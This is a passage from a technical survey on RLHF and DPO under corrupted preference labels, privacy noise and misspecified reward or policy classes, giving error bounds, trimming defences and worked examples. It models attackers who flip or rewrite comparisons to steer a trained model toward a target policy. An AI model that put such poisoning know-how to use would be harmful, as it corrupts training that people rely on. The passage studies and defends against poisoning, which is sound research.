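A learner can correct for random label flips at a known rate, but not for changes by an attacker who chooses which comparisons to alter. The guarantees for this case all have an error floor, which grows like α, √α or α^(1/4), where α is the fraction of data corrupted and the exponent depends on how well the data cover the problem. At α = 0.01 these powers are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by factors for coverage, dimension and reward range.

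### How far flipped labels can move a fit

Suppose that rewards are linear, that the attacker alters only labels, and that the feature difference between two compared responses has length at most 1. Each reversed label shifts the gradient by its comparison's feature difference, so reversing αn of the n labels shifts the average gradient by at most α. If the feature differences have a mean square of at least ξ in every direction (*uniform coverage*), the average loss has curvature at least ξ/κ, so the fitted parameters move by at most ακ/ξ. Zhou, Wu and Orabona prove a lower bound of this order on the regret of maximum likelihood followed by greedy maximization, with no special defence against corruption.

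The guarantee weakens as ξ shrinks, and ξ is at most 1/d because the mean squares along the d directions sum to at most 1. With d = 10, κ = 5 and α = 0.01, ακ/ξ is at least 0.5, which is half the range for rewards between 0 and 1.

Without uniform coverage, the attacker can concentrate on comparisons that the rest of the data say little about. Suppose 1% of the comparisons involve a certain pair of responses and the attacker reverses all of them. The fitted reward difference for that pair can then be wrong by a constant amount, which makes the root-mean-square error over all comparisons about √0.01 = 0.1 times that amount. Zhou, Wu and Orabona show that the root-mean-square error of the fit is at most of order κ√α, plus statistical error. A pessimistic policy then has a regret floor of order

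κ · √(d·C) · √α,

where C is the comparator's *relative condition number*, the largest ratio in any direction between the mean square of the feature differences under the comparator and under the data. For DPO with policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, they prove a similar bound that needs the largest C over the whole policy class.

The DPO bound also applies to rDPO, the variant that corrects for random flips. Without an attacker, it gives rDPO a rate of n^(−1/2) without requiring an invertible sample covariance, which improves on the original analysis. With an attacker, rDPO's guarantee has an error floor even if the learner knows the random flip rate exactly.

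### Trimming the data when trajectories can change too

Mandal and colleagues study a harder problem, in which annotators compare trajectories of H steps in a linear Markov decision process, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The attacker can change the trajectories as well as the labels, for example by planting comparisons with extreme features.

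The method first splits the data at random. It uses one part to estimate the covariance of the feature differences with a procedure that tolerates outliers. It then *whitens* another part, rescaling the differences so that honest ones vary about equally in every direction. Planted comparisons with extreme features now stand out, and a filtering algorithm removes them.

The next step is *trimmed maximum likelihood*, which chooses the reward parameters θ and the subset of comparisons together:

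maximize over θ and S: Σ_{i in S} log P_θ(label i), where S contains a 1 − α share of the comparisons.

Finding the exact maximum is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between two easier problems, selecting the comparisons most likely under the current θ and refitting θ to them. It stops when the likelihood improves by less than α². Mandal and colleagues prove that this takes on the order of 1/α² rounds and that the approximate solution is good enough for their theorems.

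Trimming can work without identifying every altered comparison. An altered comparison that isn't removed must fit about as well as some of the honest ones, and in logistic regression a label that already fits well has little effect on θ.

The last step is to compute a policy. Under uniform coverage, the algorithm passes the fitted reward and the remaining data to R-LSVI, an existing offline reinforcement learning method based on least-squares value iteration that tolerates corruption. Under weaker coverage, it first builds a confidence set of reward parameters whose likelihood is close to that of the fit, with a margin that includes 6αH√d to account for corruption. It then looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable parameters in the set.

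The paper's July 2026 revision gives three guarantees, which assume enough data for the statistical error to be smaller than the corruption error.

| Coverage assumption | Error floor, up to constants and logarithms | Power of α at α = 0.01 | Calls to the robust RL method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage ξ | (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ · α^(1−o(1)) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relative condition number at most C | κ·H²·d·√(Cα) + H^(5/4)·d^(3/4)·(Cα)^(1/4) | 0.32 | about H^(3/2)·d⁵/α³ |
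| Generalized coverage ratio at most ν | κ·ν·H²·d^(3/2)·√α | 0.1 | grows like 1/α |

The *generalized coverage ratio*, φ̄ᵀΣ⁻²φ̄, depends on the comparator only through its average features, φ̄. Σ is computed from the sums of the paired trajectories' features. The third guarantee also requires a finite relative condition number for feature differences, because the reward still has to be learned from comparisons.

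The rate α^(1 − o(1)) in the first row makes the guarantee look better than it is at realistic values of α. It stands for α multiplied by exp(√log(1/(2δα))), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, this factor is about 14, so the product is about 0.14, compared with √α = 0.1. The product is smaller than √α only when α is below about 0.0036. The paper's summary of its rates also omits the theorem's factor of e^(2L), where L is an upper bound on the length of a trajectory's feature vector.

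The theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5α. For a one-step problem with 100 features and L = 1, ξ is at most 0.04, so the theorem covers at most 0.8% corruption.

It is also unclear how much trimming helps under uniform coverage. If the learner can reject feature vectors above a known length, the gradient argument for flipped labels also covers rewritten trajectories. Replacing a comparison then changes the average gradient by at most 2/n, and the loss remains curved if ξ is well above α. Plain maximum likelihood would therefore also have a reward error linear in α, though with a factor of κ.

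The dependence on H and d is a more serious limit. With H = 10, d = 10, α = 0.01 and κ = ν = 1, the third floor is 316. But a policy's total reward in this model lies between −H√d and H√d, so regret can't exceed 63. Corruption would have to fall below 0.04% for the bound to be lower than that maximum. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations, in a large grid world with linear features, and leave fine-tuning language models to future work.

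### Why subgradients improve the exponent

The second and third guarantees differ mainly in what the robust RL method returns. To find the least favourable reward, the algorithm searches the confidence set for the θ that minimizes

V*(θ) − E_ref[φ(τ)ᵀθ],

where V*(θ) is the best expected reward any policy can get if θ is the true parameter. The second term subtracts the expected reward of a reference policy, because comparisons reveal only differences. For a fixed policy the expected reward is linear in θ, so V* is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. The confidence set is convex too, and the algorithm can minimize by repeatedly stepping downhill and projecting back onto the set.

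The algorithm needs a slope to step downhill, but R-LSVI returns only a policy and an estimate of its value. The algorithm therefore estimates the slope by comparing the estimated values at θ and at a point a distance μ away. If each value may be off by f, the slope may be off by 2f/μ, which is 20 when f = 0.1 and μ = 0.01. A larger μ reduces this error but blurs the function, which adds an error of order μ. The best compromise is to choose μ of order √f, which makes the final error of order √f too. Since f is of order √α under this kind of coverage, the final error is of order α^(1/4).

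Mandal and colleagues get the slope more directly, using a new robust RL method that returns a *subgradient* of V* at θ along with the policy. A subgradient is the equivalent of a gradient for a function with kinks, and here it is the vector of average features that the best policy for θ produces. The method writes the decision problem as a linear program and solves it with gradient steps, using robust estimates of the mean in place of ordinary averages. It computes the subgradient to within order f without dividing by μ, and the final error stays of order √α.

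The third guarantee has a better exponent but relies on a different coverage assumption, so it isn't always the better one. Suppose there is one prompt with ten equally common responses, each with its own feature, and the comparator always gives the same response. Then C is 5 and ν is about 23. With 100 responses, C is 50 and ν is about 2,480. In this family ν grows like C², while the second guarantee depends on C only through √C and C^(1/4). For ten responses, ν√α is smaller than (Cα)^(1/4) only if α is below about 0.00002, even ignoring the factors of d. Mandal and colleagues note that the two assumptions are not directly comparable.

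### A bounded loss for general policy classes

These arguments rely on linearity, which neural networks don't satisfy. *Square χPO* does without it, thanks to its squared loss. If p is the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the first response winning, and y is 1 when it wins and 0 when it loses, the loss on one comparison is

(p − y)².

This is the Brier score, long used to rate probabilistic forecasts. It never exceeds 1, whereas the log loss grows without limit as p moves towards certainty in the wrong direction. If p = 0.999 and the label says the response lost, the log loss is 6.9 and the squared loss is 0.998. (χPO's clipping also puts a ceiling on the log loss, but one that grows with R.)

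A bounded loss limits the error without using curvature. On the observed labels, the fitted policy's total loss is no larger than that of the policy with the true preference probabilities. The two policies' losses differ by at most 1 on each bad label, so with αn bad labels, the fitted policy's excess loss on the honest labels is at most αn. For squared loss, the expected excess per honest label equals the squared error in the preference probability. Ignoring sampling error, the mean squared error is therefore at most of order α. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound of order log(|Π|/δ)/n + α, where Π is the policy class.

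Taking the square root and converting probabilities to rewards, they obtain a regret of order

e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C · (√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α).

The symbols mean the same as in their bound for random flips. The theorem again assumes realizability and a β chosen for the comparator, so corruption is the only problem it allows for.

With R = V = 1, C = 10, and constants set to 1, the floor is below the full reward range only if α is less than 0.0018. At α = 0.01, the floor is 2.3. Zhou and colleagues expect the α term in the squared error to improve to α² when contamination is independent, which would reduce the floor to 0.23. The argument from bounded losses gives only √α because it doesn't use any information about how the bad labels are spread.

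Under squared loss, a label that contradicts a confident prediction also has almost no effect on the fit, whether the label is corrupted or correct. The loss gradient with respect to the reward difference has magnitude |p − y| under log loss and 2·|p − y|·p·(1 − p) under squared loss. When p = 0.999 and y = 0, these are 0.999 and 0.002. Squared loss therefore limits the damage from such a label when it is corrupted, but a policy that becomes confidently wrong early in training may be slow to recover.

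### Why the order of privacy and corruption matters

Platforms that protect annotators' privacy by flipping labels at random (randomized response) may also face corrupted labels, and the corruption can happen before or after the flipping. If labels are written as +1 or −1, randomized response with privacy parameter t divides the average label by c = (e^t + 1)/(e^t − 1), so the correction multiplies each label by c.

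If a careless or malicious annotator supplies a bad label before the noise is added, the noise divides the label's average effect by c and the learner multiplies it by c to correct for this, so the label counts once. If an attacker alters stored labels after the noise is added, the learner still multiplies their effect by c, even though the noise never reduced it. At t = 0.1, c is about 20, so each altered label counts about 20 times.

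Zhou and colleagues find that in Square χPO the corruption term grows from √α to √(cα) when corruption comes second. Zhou, Wu and Orabona get c√α in the linear setting with an adaptive attacker. The table shows these terms for α = 0.01 and omits the other factors in the bounds.

| Privacy parameter t | Flip rate | c | Corruption first, both analyses | Corruption second, Square χPO | Corruption second, linear analysis |
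|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 20 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 2.0 |

In both analyses, the same algorithm works for either order without the learner knowing which one occurred. The gap between the orders is only between upper bounds, but both groups think it is real because a matching separation exists for mean estimation. Zhou, Wu and Orabona suspect, however, that √c is achievable in the linear setting without uniform coverage. They expect the full factor of c to remain under uniform coverage.

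Privacy weakens the guarantee less if the learner may see the raw labels and only the trained policy has to be private. Zhou and colleagues achieve this by drawing a policy at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with its total squared loss. This again requires a bounded loss, so that changing one comparison changes the total by at most a fixed amount. The corruption term stays at √α. Drawing a policy this way is computationally impractical for large classes, and they present the result as a theoretical benchmark.

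Zhou, Wu and Orabona also tested the order of corruption and privacy by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic comparisons between safer and riskier financial advice. rDPO did better when corruption came first, and the advantage grew as t fell. The test doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling, because the order also changed how many labels ended up reversed. Corruption marked a random share of labels as reversed, and privacy noise added afterwards turned some of them back. With 10% corruption and t = 1, the final share of reversed labels would be 31.5% when corruption comes first and 34.2% when it comes second.

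### Several agents with their own preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the trimming approach to k agents who act in the same environment. Each comparison of two trajectories has k labels, one for each agent's preference, and an attacker may rewrite a fraction α of these records. The *Nash gap* replaces regret. It is the sum of how much each agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

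Coverage becomes more demanding. Even with clean data, covering an equilibrium isn't enough, because the learner also has to know that no agent would profit from leaving it. *Unilateral coverage* therefore requires data on an equilibrium and on every policy combination that differs from it in one agent's behaviour. If C is the largest coverage coefficient over these combinations, the floor is of order

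k · H^(5/2) · d^(3/4) · √(Cα).

Under uniform coverage, the floor is nearly linear in α. It includes a factor that is exponential in H, about 22,000 for H = 10.

The √α rate required a new method because the linear-programming approach that supplies subgradients for one agent has no counterpart for several agents. Nika and colleagues replace the unknown gradient of the Nash gap with a robust estimate of the difference between the average features of the two policies that generated the data. They justify this substitute by assuming that the data cover the equilibrium and deviations from it. The substitute doesn't depend on the current reward estimate, so the search for the least favourable reward moves in the same direction until it reaches the edge of the confidence set.

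Both procedures are computationally intractable because they evaluate every combination of policies. Nika and colleagues therefore give a third algorithm with a weaker goal, a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which agents may coordinate their actions through a shared random signal and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The floor is still of order √α, and the running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in the dataset size and the feature dimension.

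### Defending DPO against targeted flips

An attacker may want to move the model towards a particular policy rather than just make it worse. Yang and colleagues design defences that depend only on an upper limit K = αn on the number of reversed labels, whatever the attacker's aim. In the linear setting, each comparison has an *impact score*, which is how far reversing its label would shift the gradient and equals β times the length of its feature difference. An attacker who can only flip labels can't manipulate this score, because it is the same whichever response the label favours.

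*Trim-K* removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. Unlike trimmed maximum likelihood, it does not use how well a label fits, so it doesn't single out uncorrupted but surprising labels. *Soft-Trim-K* keeps all comparisons but gives the K highest-scoring ones smaller weights, with the smallest weight for the highest score.

Yang and colleagues compare the training gradient after attack and defence with the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full clean data. For Trim-K, the difference is at most

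(bias from removing honest data) + K·s/(n − K),

where s is the highest score among the remaining comparisons. If training stays within a bounded region where the loss has curvature at least m, the learned parameters stay within 1/m times this amount of those from clean DPO, however long training runs. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of that distance.

This guarantees only closeness to clean DPO, which may itself have high regret. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds a difference in probabilities by a KL divergence, the attack adds at most R/2 times the parameter distance to the regret if rewards lie between 0 and R. The additional floor is linear in α but again depends on curvature, which can be very small. Adding a quadratic penalty for leaving the reference parameters increases the curvature but adds further bias.

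The worst-case bound doesn't show that trimming helps. Suppose β = 1 and there are 1,000 comparisons, of which 10 have a score of 2 and the rest a score of 0.2. With K = 10, flips can shift the average gradient of undefended DPO by at most 0.020. Trim-K reduces the attack's remaining effect to 0.002, but the paper's general bound on the bias from removing data adds 0.022, for a total of 0.024. Trimming can't lower the total bound for any set of scores, because the bias bound already includes the largest shift the attacker could cause without a defence. Trimming helps if the actual bias is much smaller than its bound, which depends on whether the removed comparisons carry information that the others lack.

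Yang and colleagues tested this on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using 160,000 training comparisons and fixed text embeddings as features. They reversed 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows the KL divergence from the clean DPO policy to each trained policy, so lower is better.

| Attack | Method | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-impact comparisons | DPO | 0.155 |
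| Highest-impact comparisons | Soft-Trim-K | 0.064 |
| Highest-impact comparisons | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Towards a target policy | DPO with quadratic penalty | 0.1296 |
| Towards a target policy | Soft-Trim-K with quadratic penalty | 0.1232 |
| Towards a target policy | Trim-K with quadratic penalty | 0.1176 |

The first attack is the ideal case for Trim-K, since the defender removes the same comparisons that the attacker reversed. The remaining divergence of 0.018 therefore comes from training on less data. Its small size suggests that the actual bias here was far below the worst case. Against the targeted attack, trimming reduces the divergence by only 9% compared with the penalty alone.

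In tests on this and two other datasets, the penalized defences stayed closer to clean DPO than undefended DPO did when the attacker reversed 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer reversals, the bias from the defence could outweigh the damage it prevented. Choosing K involves the same trade-off, because setting it below the true number of flips voids the guarantee and setting it far above that number discards uncorrupted comparisons.

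## Does pessimism still work when the reward class is misspecified?

Pessimism guards only against reward functions in the class that are consistent with the data. If the true reward is outside the class, the standard pessimistic algorithm can do worse with 10,000 comparisons than with 100. A more tolerant version restores a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparator policy, but it requires knowing roughly how wrong the class is.

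### The confidence set and the proof

Let L(r) be the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under a reward function r. The standard *confidence set* contains every r in the class R with

L(r) ≤ (smallest L in R) + c · log(|R|/δ)/n.

Write A(π; r) for the expected reward of π under r minus that of π_ref. The learner rates each policy by the smallest A(π; r) over the confidence set, and π̂ is the policy with the highest rating. Its regret satisfies

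J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = A(π⋆; r⋆) − A(π̂; r⋆)

≤ A(π⋆; r⋆) − min A(π̂; r), **because r⋆ is in the set**,

≤ A(π⋆; r⋆) − min A(π⋆; r), because π̂ has the highest rating,

≤ √(C − 1) · max ‖e_r‖, by Cauchy–Schwarz.

Here e_r is the error of r, centred under π_ref as before, and C measures the comparator's coverage. The bound does not depend on the coverage of π̂. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates this with a slot-machine problem. An arm with few samples may look best by luck, but a learner who ranks arms by the lower end of a confidence interval will still prefer a good arm with many samples.

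The step in bold needs realizability. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no reward function in the class R has a total log-likelihood that exceeds that of the true reward r⋆ by more than a constant times log(|R|/δ). The likelihood of r⋆ is therefore high enough to meet the confidence set's threshold, but the set contains only functions in R, so it can include r⋆ only if R does.

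The bound on ‖e_r‖ also relies on realizability. If r⋆ is a candidate, the best fit is at least as likely as r⋆, so every member of the set is nearly as likely as r⋆ and must predict preferences similar to those r⋆ predicts. Without realizability, even the best fit may be poor.

### How more data can make the policy worse

We constructed a small example of the failure with one prompt, three responses, and a class containing only the reward functions r₁ and r₂.

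| Response | Share of π_ref | True reward | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 49% | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| b | 49% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| c | 2% | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

r₁ understates the gap between a and b, but it ranks the best response first and has a pointwise error of only 0.25. r₂ is exact on the common responses and badly overrates the rare one. If both responses in each comparison come from π_ref, the mean KL divergence from the true preferences is 0.0129 for r₁ and 0.0065 for r₂, so the likelihood favours r₂.

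With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the set allows a gap of log 40 ≈ 3.7 in total log-likelihood. The expected gap between r₁ and r₂ is 0.0064 per comparison, which adds up to 3.7 after about 575 comparisons.

With 100 comparisons, the set usually contains both reward functions. The ratings of a, b and c are then 0.26, −0.51 and −0.49, so the pessimistic policy always gives a and has no regret. With 10,000 comparisons, the set almost certainly contains only r₂, so pessimism reduces to greedy maximization of r₂. The ratings of a and c become 0.49 and 0.69, and the policy always gives c. Its regret is 1, and its true reward of 0 is below the reference policy's 0.49.

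A class with only two reward functions is artificial. If this one also contained their weighted averages, the best fit would be about 35% r₁ and would rank a highest. But making the class convex doesn't always prevent this failure. In the linear example of Gopalan and colleagues, where 98% of comparisons involve the same two responses, the confidence set converges on a reward function that ranks the best response last.

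Reward ensembles have a similar weakness. An ensemble is several reward models trained on the same comparisons, and a cautious learner optimizes the lowest of their scores. If the models all come from one misspecified class and are trained on plenty of data, they may well learn the same wrong reward.

### Widening the set

Suppose the class has pointwise misspecification ε, and let r̄ be a member within ε of the true reward. The repair is to make the threshold large enough that r̄ stays in the set. By the earlier bounds on the KL divergence, the expected loss of r̄ exceeds that of the true reward by at most ε²/4. The excess over the best fit in R can't be larger, so the threshold

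ε²/4 + c · log(|R|/δ)/n

keeps r̄ in the set with high probability, for a suitable constant c. In the example, ε²/4 is 0.0156, comfortably above the gap of 0.0064. The set then keeps r₁ even with unlimited data, and the policy always gives a.

The proof now goes through with r̄ in place of r⋆. Switching from r⋆ to r̄ changes the expected rewards of π⋆ and π̂ by at most ε each, so

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε + A(π⋆; r̄) − A(π̂; r̄)

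≤ 2ε + A(π⋆; r̄) − min A(π⋆; r)

≤ 2ε + √(C − 1) · (ε + max ‖e_r‖).

With unlimited data, every member of the wider set has an expected loss within ε²/2 of the true reward's, which makes ‖e_r‖ at most √(κ/2)·ε. The error floor is therefore at most

2ε + √(C − 1) · (1 + √(κ/2)) · ε,

which is of order √C·ε if κ is treated as a constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and C = 10, it comes to 0.098. With finite data, the statistical term from the clean bound comes on top, up to constants.

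The C in this floor is the comparator's alone. Pessimism has removed the dependence on C(π̂), but the comparator's √C still multiplies ε.

The 2ε term requires ε to bound the misspecification *pointwise*. If r̄ were accurate only on average, its error on π̂ could be √C(π̂)·ε, and the bound would again depend on the all-policy coefficient. Suppose the class in the example contained only r₂. Its average misspecification would be 0.168, lower than the average error of r₁, but no threshold could help because the set would have no other member that gives c a lower value.

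### The margin for corrupted labels

Corruption calls for a wider set even if R contains the true reward, because altered comparisons can make the true reward look unlikely. For trajectories of H steps with d features per step, Mandal and colleagues use the threshold

6αH√d + 2 · (d/n) · log(Hn/δ).

The second term is the usual statistical one and goes to zero as n grows, but the first remains. In the paper's model, a trajectory's reward lies between −H√d and H√d, so a single comparison can contribute at most 2H√d to the difference in log-likelihood between two parameters. If an attacker controls αn comparisons, those comparisons contribute at most 2αH√d to the average difference. The constant in the paper is three times that.

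The error in the reward grows with the square root of the threshold. The misspecification margin is quadratic in ε, so it adds an error floor linear in ε, while the corruption margin is linear in α and adds a floor of order √α. Under the milder model of independent contamination, the true reward's excess loss is at most κα², so a margin of that size is enough with unlimited data. This again suggests that a floor linear in α is possible under that model.

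The margin for an attacker can also be so wide that the set includes the zero reward whatever the labels are. A reward function that is zero everywhere predicts a 50% chance for every comparison, so its average loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Since no fit has a loss below zero, the zero reward is always in the set once 6αH√d exceeds 0.69. No policy is better than π_ref under the zero reward, so a pessimistic learner gains nothing by leaving π_ref. This happens when α reaches 1.2% for one-step problems with 100 features, and 0.37% for H = 10 and d = 10.

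For linear rewards, a common alternative is an ellipsoid around the fitted parameters. Zhou, Wu and Orabona keep every θ whose distance from the fit, measured by the covariance of the feature differences, is at most a radius Γ. Minimizing over the ellipsoid amounts to subtracting a penalty proportional to Γ from the fitted reward, which is larger for policies whose average features differ from those of π_ref in poorly covered directions. Γ has to include both a term that shrinks with n and the κ√α by which corruption can shift the fit, so that the true parameters stay inside the ellipsoid.

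### A penalty that doesn't need an accurate member

The learner can also penalize poor coverage directly. In an appendix on numerical rewards, Lee and colleagues choose the policy that maximizes

Ĵ(π) − γ · √(C(π) − 1),

where γ is an upper bound on ‖e‖, the error of the fitted reward on the data. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the penalty is at least as large as any overestimate of the policy's reward relative to π_ref. The regret is then at most 2γ·√(C − 1), where C again belongs to the comparator.

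This argument depends on the class only through γ, so it also applies to comparisons and holds under average misspecification. If the class contains only r₂ and the learner sets γ = 0.168, the penalized score is 0.83 for a and 0.02 for c, so the policy outputs a. The chi-squared penalty works for a similar reason.

A penalty based on density ratios can't use the structure of the reward class. In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, this penalty rules out the best response, while a confidence set finds it. A confidence set makes better use of the data when the reward class can be trusted.

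### Why the data can't choose the radius

Every version of the repair needs a bound on ε or α in advance. For least squares over a finite class, the γ² of Lee and colleagues contains the term 2ε², where their ε also counts errors that depend only on the prompt. They note that the learner could use a worst-case bound, but that it can be too crude when misspecification is small. If rewards and predictions lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case bound on ε² is 4. For a true ε of 0.05, the penalty is then 40 times as large as it needs to be. When C(π) is above 1.5, the penalty exceeds the whole reward range, so the learner hardly moves away from π_ref.

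A moderate overestimate of ε does less harm than an underestimate. With the wider confidence set, rewards between 0 and 1, C = 10 and a true ε of 0.01, assuming an ε of 0.1 raises the bound on the floor from 0.098 to about 0.39. If the learner assumes too small a value, r̄ may fall outside the set and the guarantee no longer holds.

The learner can't estimate ε from how badly the best reward function fits, because the smallest average loss is the sum of the misfit and the entropy of the labels, and the learner doesn't know the entropy. A pair on which annotators split 73 to 27 has an entropy of 0.58, while the misfit of r₂ in the example is only 0.0065 per comparison. Fresh comparisons from π_ref don't help either, as in the earlier example with two predictors.

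With only three responses, the learner could still detect the problem. Among 10,000 comparisons, about 196 are between a and c, and a wins 73% of them, whereas r₂ predicts 45%. But a language model rarely produces the same pair of responses twice, so the learner has to pool different pairs, and errors can cancel within a pool. Even a good estimate of the average misfit is weak evidence about the pointwise error on responses that are rare in the data.

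*Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that no method for selecting among several linear classes using a fixed dataset can optimally balance approximation error, statistical complexity and coverage. A larger class has less approximation error but is harder to fit, and its coverage may be worse too. In ordinary supervised learning, many methods nearly achieve the best balance between approximation error and statistical complexity, and a weaker guarantee of this kind is possible for estimating the value of a given policy. The theorem concerns the choice of a class, so it doesn't directly rule out choosing a radius for one class. It does suggest that the difficulty comes from choosing a policy offline, since the data may contain no information about how well each candidate policy would do.

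New comparisons between the outputs of a cautious and a bold policy would often show which policy is better, but the problem would then no longer be offline.

### Liu and colleagues' max-min objective

Optimizing over a confidence set is hard for neural networks. Liu, Lu and colleagues replace the hard threshold with a price for misfit and choose the policy π that maximizes

min over r in R of { η · (A(π; r) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r) }.

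In this objective, the learner may replace π_ref inside A with a baseline policy of its choice. The minimization over r favors reward functions under which π performs poorly, but penalizes any loss of likelihood. A small η gives this penalty more relative weight and keeps r close to the maximum-likelihood fit, while a large η allows more pessimism.

Their theorem assumes that R contains the true reward and that all rewards in R lie between 0 and R_max. It sets β = 1/√n and

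η = √(24·log(|R|/δ)/n) / (1 + e^R_max)²,

with a covering number in place of |R| for infinite classes. Up to constants, the regret is then at most

[(1 + e^R_max)² · (C + 1) · √log(|R|/δ) + KL(π⋆‖π_ref)] / √n.

C is again specific to the comparator. But even with the theorem's exact constants, the first part of the bound is still about 1.2 at n = 100,000, with R_max = 1, C = 10, a million candidates and δ = 0.05.

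The proof again needs r⋆ to be one of the reward functions in the minimum. If the class only contains an r̄ within ε, we can repeat the argument with r̄. Ignoring sampling error and the KL penalty, we get

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε + √(C − 1)·ε + κη(C − 1)/4 + ε²/(4η).

The last term appears because r̄ fits worse than the true reward by up to ε²/4, and the objective weights misfit 1/η times as heavily as reward. In the theorem, η shrinks like 1/√n, so this term grows like √n. With ε = 0.05 and the numbers above, it is 0.43 for a million comparisons and 4.3 for 100 million.

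The best η is ε/√(κ(C − 1)), which is 0.0074 here. It gives a floor of 0.42, again of order √C·ε. The theorem's η falls below 0.0074 at about 39,000 comparisons and should stop shrinking there, but finding that point requires knowing ε and C.

The example with r₁ and r₂ confirms that the problem affects the policy as well as the bound. With the theorem's η and the expected losses, the policy always chooses *a* when there are at most about 300 comparisons. As the number of comparisons grows, it chooses *c* increasingly often, and from about 8,500 on it always chooses *c*.

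The objective owes its popularity to a simpler form. If the class is convex, or nearly so in a technical sense, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. For a fixed r, the best policy π_r under the KL penalty has a known formula, and its penalized reward minus the reward of a baseline response a₀ equals

−β · log(π_r(a₀|x)/π_ref(a₀|x)).

Choosing the reward r to lower the policy's score relative to the baseline therefore makes baseline responses more likely under π_r. The objective becomes the DPO loss plus ηβ times the ordinary imitation loss on baseline responses. Liu and colleagues call this regularized preference optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. In their example with a single comparison, DPO may give the worst response half the time, while RPO always gives the preferred one.

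Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two language models with about 7 billion parameters. They fixed η at 0.005 after comparing trained models on held-out prompts, instead of using the theorem's value. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO beat DPO in 56% of 150 comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither result clearly differs from a tie. RPO did keep the probability of the preferred responses much higher during training, as expected from the imitation loss.

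### Recent work on the assumption

Recent theory on offline comparisons often still assumes realizability. For example, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that its regularizer against reward hacking is equivalent to a form of pessimism, assuming that rewards are linear in fixed features and that the true parameters lie within a bounded distance of the fitted ones.

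In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) study a learner that maximizes one group's expected reward while keeping a protected group's above a minimum. The learner can certify a policy by subtracting a margin, which shrinks as n grows, from the protected group's estimated reward and checking that the result still exceeds the minimum. They assume realizability but warn that fitting a linear layer on a frozen network doesn't establish it, and that under misspecification the error bounds must include an approximation error that need not vanish.

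If the learner omits that error, the certificate can be false. Suppose the rewards in the three-response example belong to the protected group and the minimum is 0.8. With enough data, this learner would certify the policy that always gives c, which has an estimated reward of 1.2 but a true reward of 0.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) drops the realizability assumption and proves that suitably built confidence sets still work. But its learner observes numerical rewards, collects new data during training and uses the sets for optimism. An optimistic learner that overrates a response will try it and observe its reward, which an offline learner can't do.

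## What if the policy class or the preference model is wrong?

DPO uses β·log(π/π_ref) as its reward, so any limit on the policies it can represent also limits the rewards it can fit. Two-stage RLHF fits its reward separately. A larger network relaxes DPO's limit, but it doesn't help if no reward function can describe the annotators' preferences, for example because different groups want different things. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates these two problems and notes that more model capacity may not remove misspecification.

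### A true reward outside the class

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two-stage RLHF with DPO when rewards are linear in d_R features and policies' log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalization. The KL penalty adds to the regret of both methods. Apart from that addition and factors for coverage, regret under realizability is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. The DPO term grows as β shrinks, so β can't be set close to zero, and the best choice of β gives √(d_P/n). With 10 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 100,000 comparisons, these rates are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO.

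If the best linear reward is only within ε of the true one pointwise, Nika and colleagues add a floor of 2ε to the bound for RLHF. For DPO they add the smaller of 2ε and a term of order

β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_β),

where π_β is the best of all policies under the KL penalty and π_θ is the best one in the policy class. If the divergence stays bounded, β of order 1/√n sends this term to zero. They conclude that DPO can avoid the error of the reward class because it never fits a separate reward.

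However, the same theorem assumes that the policy class contains π_β, which makes the divergence zero. It therefore compares a DPO learner whose class is right with an RLHF learner whose class is wrong. Without that assumption, the term need not vanish, because β·KL(π‖π_β) is exactly how far the penalized reward of π falls below the maximum. For example, suppose three responses have true rewards 0, 0 and 1, π_ref is uniform, and the class contains only policies proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). These policies give the best response with probability at most 1/3. As β shrinks, the divergence grows like 1/β, and β times the divergence tends to 2/3.

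Plain maximum likelihood can also do worse than the 2ε floor for RLHF, because it can amplify ε, as in the earlier example with two predictors. We constructed an example where the same happens with linear rewards when the learner fits the weights of two features.

| Response | Features | Share of π_ref | True reward | Accurate member | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.1, 1) | 33.3% | 0.25 | 0.215 | 0.25 |
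| b | (0, 1) | 33.3% | 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.20 |
| c | (1, 1) | 0.01% | 0 | 0.035 | 0.66 |
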